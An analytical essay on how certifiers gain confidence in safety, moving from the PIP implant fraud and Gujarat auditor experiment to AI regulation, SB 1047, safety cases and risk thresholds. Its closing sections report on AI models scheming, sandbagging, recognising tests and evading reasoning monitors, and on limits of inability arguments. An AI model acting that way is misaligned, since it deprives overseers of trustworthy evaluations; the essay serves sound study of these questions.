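European law let a medical device manufacturer choose a private certifier, called a notified body, from dozens that governments had authorised. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which approved its quality system for making breast implants. PIP's official documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel made from industrial silicone, and its employees hid the evidence before inspections.

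TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants. A court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which gave the certifier a reason not to inspect too closely, but nobody has shown that this caused it to miss the fraud. The inspection method is enough to explain the failure, since an auditor with no financial tie to PIP could have read the same false documents and toured the same tidied factory. A patient who sued argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed how little approved gel the company was buying.

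The patient's case reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The ruling gave certifiers little reason to look for fraud they did not already suspect. French judges later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, but German courts rejected claims against it. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

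### The Gujarat experiment

These three cases show how certification can fail, but not how often it does or which reform would help. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence. In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

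The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for false reporting. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly placed 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

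- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

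Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors of those factories did not know that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the engineers found 19% in that range. The table gives approximate results for all the pollutants together. Its last row assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, so the true shares may be lower.

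| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess in the auditors' figure | 29 points | 5 points |
| Highest possible share of "within the limit" reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported violations more often under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the new incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

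Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate is also partly due to a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

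The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Honest reports changed behaviour where they were likely to lead to a serious penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

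### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part of the reform separately, so they tested the parts together. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat readings. They expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if factories hired their own auditors.

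The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. At factories under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent repeat reading, presumably because they realised that someone might check them again.

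Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but as of 2019 had not introduced repeat readings on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The experiment had not tested this version of the reform. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required environmental auditors to be assigned at random nationwide, but left their fees to later guidelines.

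### From pollution to AI risk

Proposals for auditing AI companies have since borrowed random assignment and pooled payment, and the Gujarat result partly supports them. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for future work has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by a textile mill. Some of an AI evaluator's findings are also easy to check. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, or confirm that a safeguard was switched on.

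The chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is much harder to check than factory emissions. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the result with a legal limit. No instrument measures the probability of an event that has never happened, and two honest experts may disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. If a regulator paid evaluators for matching a second expert's estimate, they would have a reason to predict that estimate instead of reporting their own.

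Random assignment would also be harder with few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and an engineer could sample a factory's waste water without first spending months learning how the factory worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators more time to grow close to the company.

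A slanted judgement about AI risk is hard to prove wrong, so its chance of exposure (q in the earlier formula) is low. Repeat checks would therefore deter less than they did in Gujarat, and it would matter more that the company had no say in the evaluator's future work.

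## 2023 to 2025: the call to wait for confidence reaches AI

In early 2023 an American company needed nobody's approval to train or release an AI model, however powerful. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Its signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and they wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols.

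The signatories wanted well-justified confidence in a system's safety before training began, whereas most certifiers step in later, before a product is sold. The nearest parallel in drug regulation is the FDA's control over human trials. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories said that point had arrived.

### The pause and its critics

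More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on it. Critics complained that the letter fed hype about AI, ignored present harms such as discrimination, and would let other countries catch up.

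The organisers replied within days in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They pointed out that the heads of leading laboratories had acknowledged serious risks, and said that worrying about future systems did not mean ignoring present harms. They thought six months was too short for rivals to catch up, but accepted that better oversight would take longer to build. These two replies are in tension, because a pause long enough to build that oversight might also let rivals catch up. In 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

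The organisers cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. But those scientists were not competing to sell a product. The organisers suspected that AI companies would also like to pause but felt they couldn't do it alone.

No leading laboratory paused. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls declining to sign the letter but being glad it existed, which he now considers a mistake. He thinks opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

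### Who should have to prove what?

The letter did not specify who would have to supply the evidence. In 2023 researchers were developing evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. Some of them assumed that a model was safe to release if the testers found nothing wrong. One participant in an online forum objected that year that this put the burden of proof on a few outside testers, when it belonged on the developer. They wanted developers to submit evidence of safety to a government body, as drug companies do. If finding nothing wrong were enough, a model that nobody had time to examine properly would be allowed, much as untested chemicals were under the American law of 1976.

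*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a proposal for regulation. A regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe that concerned it and set a risk threshold for each. A developer would then have to show that its activities kept each risk below its threshold. The table below shows illustrative thresholds from the paper. The last column gives the ratio of L (the loss from a wrongful approval) to B (the loss from a wrongful refusal) that would justify each threshold.

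| Risk | Illustrative threshold | Implied ratio of L to B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons, or widespread loss of control of AI | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Wasil and colleagues did not say what period these probabilities cover, and the combined risk depends on it. If the strictest threshold applies to each developer each year, ten developers at that threshold create a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. If it applies to each new model, and each developer releases ten models a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

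They suggested three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps to train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model has learnt the task or only how to produce answers that look right to a novice. Cognitive evidence comes from a model's internal workings. A developer might have to pick out the deceptive models from 100 that behave identically in the test, using only tools that examine those workings. Developmental evidence concerns the training process, and ideally includes mathematical guarantees that the process produces safe systems. Developers would also have to show good security, a strong safety culture and the ability to respond to an emergency.

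Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that little of this evidence existed in 2024. They wrote that models were highly vulnerable to users who set out to defeat their safeguards, and that some models could detect when they were being tested. Research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could much strengthen a case for safety, and there were few mathematical guarantees for the most capable systems.

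### Is the rule a ban?

These gaps support the main objection to putting the burden of proof on developers. A critic in the forum exchange argued that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a rule that demanded one would ban AI development. If officials applied the rule loosely instead, they might accept evidence that had little to do with safety, such as thousands of pages of paperwork that only large companies could afford to produce, or proof of a narrow claim, such as that a model never used a racial slur.

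Another participant replied that developers should have to provide evidence, not conclusive proof. A developer might report how hard it had tried to attack its own model and what it had found. The participant who had started the discussion also wanted regulators to accept different kinds of evidence, including how a developer had trained its model. This flexibility would particularly help with deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass any test of its behaviour, and it may be easier to avoid training such a model than to detect one.

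Whether the rule amounts to a ban depends on the standard of proof and on the model. Requiring certainty would stop every model, and Judge Weinstein made a similar point about criminal trials. At a lower standard, the developer of a weak model can meet the burden by showing that the model fails at every step of a dangerous task, even with expert help. The developer of a stronger model has to show that its safeguards work, which is harder, but it can make its case easier by asking to release the model only to a small group of users. Supporting a risk threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe, and researchers cannot run any. In 2024 such a threshold would have stopped any model that might plausibly help to cause a catastrophe, and supporters of the rule would consider that the right result.

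The reply has a weakness too. Moving the burden of proof from the testers to the developer changes little if a regulator accepts the developer's word that it searched hard and found nothing. The standard also needs to specify how thorough the search must be.

Participants in the exchange also disagreed about which certifier to copy. One preferred aviation regulators to the FDA because the FDA had kept good medicines from patients. Another answered that excessive caution in aviation mostly costs money and draws few complaints, but a regulator that blocked a useful AI model would anger people as much as one that blocked a useful drug.

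### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated how much evidence to demand from developers. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and later versions added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

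The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered an early version of the bill in April. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, and certify under penalty of perjury any finding that it could. A developer that could not exclude this possibility could still train and release the model if it adopted a list of safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

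By June the bill required "reasonable assurance", the phrase American law uses for nuclear reactors, that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model. This comes close to requiring approval in advance, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) insisted that the bill did not create a state licensing regime.

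Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) rejected opponents' claim that developers would have to guarantee that no use of their models could cause a catastrophe. It noted that, under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected more broadly that the bill would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

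Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, made a more specific criticism in a letter that July. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to say what would provide reasonable assurance. The company had spent months writing its own safety framework, yet found many ambiguities the first time it applied the framework to a product. It wanted the state to require companies to publish their safety plans and be honest about them, but to let the companies decide what the plans contained. Under this proposal, a company would be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

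Wiener accepted much of this in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They included replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The table compares the three versions.

| | April | June | Final version, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's main duty | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Provide reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
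| Outside check before release | None | Auditor's certificate, from 2028 | None; annual audits from 2026 |
| Fines without harm or an imminent threat | Possible | Possible | Not possible |

Assurance depends on good evidence that a model is safe, and a developer can take all the care a sensible company would and still not have that evidence. Under the June version, not having it would have counted against the developer. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the state would normally have had to prove the risk in court. The developer's statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after release. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, since courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries.

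The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach". The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024), and the Senate gave final approval a day later.

Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he did not say how much evidence of safety developers should have to provide. When legislators considered a successor in 2025, the same Assembly committee quoted a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that early measures might prove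 unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence might make it impossible to reduce the risk.

### Approval before release or liability after harm

The August amendments moved SB 1047 away from approval in advance and towards liability. Under a liability rule, the developer rather than a certifier decides whether its system is safe enough, and a court considers the question only after someone has been harmed. The injured person must then normally prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

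The same evidence can lead to opposite results under the two systems. Suppose terrorists use an AI model to plan an attack, and the evidence suggests a 40% chance that they would have failed without it. The victims would probably lose an ordinary negligence case, because the attack would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. But a regulator who expected a 40% chance that the model would make such a difference would have had ample reason to refuse approval.

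*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) sets out three advantages of liability. Courts can judge each case in light of what developers knew at the time, while a regulator may be enforcing rules that are already out of date. It is harder for a company to capture many courts than one agency. Liability can also encourage precautions that no regulator has thought of, because a court may find a developer careless even if it followed the rules.

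It works much less well for a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Its value to society is

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion.

A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only $100 million to it. If the victims would win in court only half the time, the value falls to $50 million. A company that cared only about its legal costs would refuse to spend $200 million on the safeguard, although society would gain five times that amount. Such a company would also have no reason to prevent a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody could sue afterward.

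Fines under SB 1047 would not have closed this gap. The limit for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million, although the state could also seek damages. A legislature could require companies to carry insurance for more than they are worth, but insurers usually cap what they will pay and may refuse to cover a risk that nobody can estimate. Congress made insurance compulsory for nuclear power in 1957, but reactors also needed a licence.

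Anthropic saw it as an advantage of liability that honest sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril. But other people would also be harmed if the sceptics were wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that judge them safest, even if that judgement is mistaken. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage a company from investigating a danger, since its own records could later help to prove that it had been careless. SB 1047 addressed this disincentive by requiring developers to test their models and keep detailed results. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should supplement regulation but cannot replace it. Liability may be mostly sufficient for harms that a company could afford to pay for, but for larger ones somebody has to be able to stop the system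 beforehand.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another public appeal, this time about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every mental task. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do so "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. More than 134,000 people had signed by 2026.

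Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement had no time limit, and it set conditions for ending the ban. But it did not specify who could declare the two conditions met. Somebody would have to choose which scientists to ask, how much disagreement a consensus allows, and what level of safety counts as "safely." Scientists at AI companies know the systems best but have a financial interest in the answer. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is far from a consensus on safety. The other condition, public support, gives the people who would bear the risk a say in whether to accept it, but it is not evidence that a system is safe.

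According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, thought any attempt to carry out the statement would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a goal before agreeing on how to reach it. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Both replies justify signing the statement, but neither identifies a certifier.

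Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, governed by an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which SB 1047 would have applied, and inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips. The council would presumably also decide when to lift the ban. It could enforce its decisions better than a panel of scientists could, but its founding members would be the two main competitors in AI, and either might let its own interests sway its judgment of the science. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous.

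One reader of Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Mowshowitz wants the risk to be very low but not zero, and does not believe anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. Supporters accept a long delay because a mistake could be permanent. Ball was particularly troubled by a ban "until proven safe", because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. If he is right, waiting would produce no new knowledge and give scientists no new reason to agree. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as narrowly as possible and keep today's models available, so researchers could keep studying them. But a scientist who doubts that lessons from weaker models apply to superintelligence might never join the consensus.

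## 2024 to 2026: safety cases for AI models and how much confidence they give

In 2024 researchers began adapting the safety case to AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and British operators of reactors and oil platforms write them for their regulators. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most influential versions for AI. In it, the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator, acts on it. The developer has the burden of proof, because the decision-maker assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

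By then, four AI companies had published safety frameworks, their general policies for testing frontier models. A safety case covers a single system and must justify the framework as well as show that the company followed it. For example, if a framework allows the release of any model that scores below a certain mark on a test of biological knowledge, the company must explain in the safety case why that mark is low enough.

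Buhl and colleagues illustrated the method with an imaginary model.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | A model open to anyone with a free account, with a second AI system that reports suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
| Argument | The model cannot do any of the dangerous things that experts have identified, even if it tries |
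| Evidence | Test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the model, and forecasts of how far better tools could improve it |

They did not claim that this sketch would be good enough for a real model. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, experience alone could support the objective only after 30 million years of use without a disaster. Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from the argument that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a disaster.

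### What the early attempts got wrong

In March 2026 Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York complained that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They objected mainly that developers wrote the case at the end of development. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing the danger at each stage of its design, and bird-strike tests supply only part of the evidence. A developer that trains a model, looks for dangerous abilities and finds none has done only the testing.

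Feakins and colleagues would begin with the training data. A model can help with chemical weapons partly because it learned from texts about relevant chemistry. The developer may be unable to remove all of these texts, but it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record the risk that remains. Someone with the authority to accept that risk then does so or pays for more work.

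They also found steps missing from the arguments. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote a template that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. The template had no argument for why that evidence would have revealed such a risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic criticism. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case includes collecting evidence from the start of development. Their answer works only if developers follow the method, which did not happen with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

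In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raised a newer problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but developers now work under great time pressure, and AI can produce a coherent document that no human understands. Barrett and colleagues want the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand.

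The researchers tried out the idea on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots working alongside people. They have not yet tested whether the idea would expose an executive who had merely learnt the right answers.

### How much risk is manageable?

A safety case needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it was adequately reduced. Most of the thresholds they published describe what a model can do and leave out how likely it is to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", for help in making biological weapons, identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),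 one company scored 7% for setting a risk tolerance. The evaluators wanted it to state the largest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity.

Researchers have suggested very different risk limits. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, while Wasil and colleagues had used 1 in 100,000 as an illustration for AI-enabled biological weapons. Neither team derived its figure from the harm and benefit at stake.

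*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common method based on expected harm. The expected harm from each kind of attack is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. The harm that an AI model adds is the difference between the expected harm with the model and without it.

Suppose that criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. Restricting the model to vetted users might cut the added harm to $50 million. A threshold of $100 million in added harm would then allow a restricted release but not a general one.

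The method lets outsiders compare companies whose policies use different terms. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on the additional harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. But the inputs are very uncertain. Their estimate of the annual cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 1% increase could be anything from $1 billion to $10 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

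Expected harm also treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, although society could absorb the smaller loss much more easily. Feakins and colleagues consider human extinction, which a conventional risk assessment might have to treat as an infinite loss. The decision threshold would then be 100%, and no model with any chance of causing extinction could pass. They suggest the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. This does not solve the problem, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit by some other means.

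*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes setting thresholds through deliberation among many affected groups, with a safety margin for errors in the estimates. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, provides some evidence of what the public would want. In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

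Refusing a 1% risk implies that the catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as losing those benefits. This gives some support to a threshold above 99% but does not show how far above. Survey respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and the question about delay was based on the assumption that waiting would make AI safer. Aviation is also an imprecise comparison, because its figure of 1 in 30 million is a passenger's risk of death on a single flight, whereas the forecasts of 2% to 12% that Noetel cites are for a catastrophe at any time before 2100.

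### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model is the inability argument, which is the argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A developer that can show this does not have to prove that its safeguards work or that the model has good intentions. But inability becomes harder to show as developers make their models more capable.

The argument that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend, was already in difficulty in 2024. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) works through an example involving an AI agent. The developer first trains the model on half of the tests, so that it is less likely to fail the rest through poor prompting or deliberate underperformance. The model then reasons well enough about scheming, and succeeds at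 enough acts of sabotage, that the developer cannot claim it is incapable.

Google DeepMind published a more hopeful case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It claimed that Gemini did not have both. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, records that Gemini solved two of five stealth tests and two of eleven situational awareness tests.

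Six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised the case's clarity but found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, or said which employees would use the model and with what access. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the case when it deployed Gemini or had written it only as research. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision and set out to show that the system was unsafe, so their verdict may be harsh for a research paper.

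The reviewers first disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which nobody had tried to hide, crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. A model with permission to change important software might do similar damage in one step, before anyone could respond. The example is a strong objection to DeepMind's broadest claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about scheming, since the outage was an accident. The reviewers' other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital $460 million in 2012, falls short of the $1 billion they used to define severe financial harm.

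They then asked how much the tests proved, using confirmation theory, which compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show great stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the stronger claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They found the same pattern for situational awareness.

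### What a failed test is worth

The reviewers gave no numerical estimates, because the probabilities are subjective and the tests overlap, but an invented example shows why a failed test may prove little. Suppose that a certifier is 90% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The model attempts a task that requires the ability, and fails. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, and would otherwise succeed by luck. A model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the testers used poor prompts or because it held back. The certifier's confidence that the model lacks the ability should now be

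(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.855 / 0.915, or about 93%.

One measure of confirmation is the ratio of the two failure rates, here 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean the test was worthless. To raise confidence from 90% to 99.9%, the certifier would need a ratio of 111.

| Chance that a model with the ability fails the test | Confidence after one failed test |
|---|---|
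| 60% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 99.88% |

Even a test that caught 99% of capable models would leave the certifier just short of 99.9%.

Another approach is to run more tests. If the results are independent, the certifier can multiply the ratios. Three failures at the original 60% rate would raise confidence to 97.3%, and eleven would raise it to 99.93%, above the threshold.

DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them were very similar checks of whether the model would notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. In the invented example, mistaking three tests for eleven would lower the estimated chance that the model has the ability from 2.7% to 0.07%.

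The stealth tests had a similar weakness. The reviewers judged that only two of the five meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and they call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". OpenAI also studies "metagaming", a broader habit in which a model reasons about how people will grade or supervise it. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model would have to do it to get around its monitors. Testers usually detect it by reading the reasoning a model writes before answering, but OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible there.

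The signs of evaluation awareness grew stronger in 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor. The model also wrote out less of its reasoning, so the true rate of evaluation awareness may have been higher. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published safety assessment of the model, to add that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings.

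Two months later, the evidence was even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These findings mostly concern whether a model chooses to misbehave, but hidden ability would be an even greater problem for an inability argument. Return to the certifier who starts out 90% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose that the remaining 10% includes a 2% chance that the model has the ability and recognises and deliberately fails every test. More tests of the same kind can never rule out that possibility, so confidence cannot rise above

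0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or about 97.8%.

Balesni and colleagues suggest training a model on some of the tests, which may bring out abilities it would otherwise hide. The reviewers of the Gemini case noted that DeepMind had used no such technique.

Tests also lose their value when models pass nearly every task, because the results then give testers little idea of the models' upper limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build harder ones. By November, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, according to a report METR published that month.

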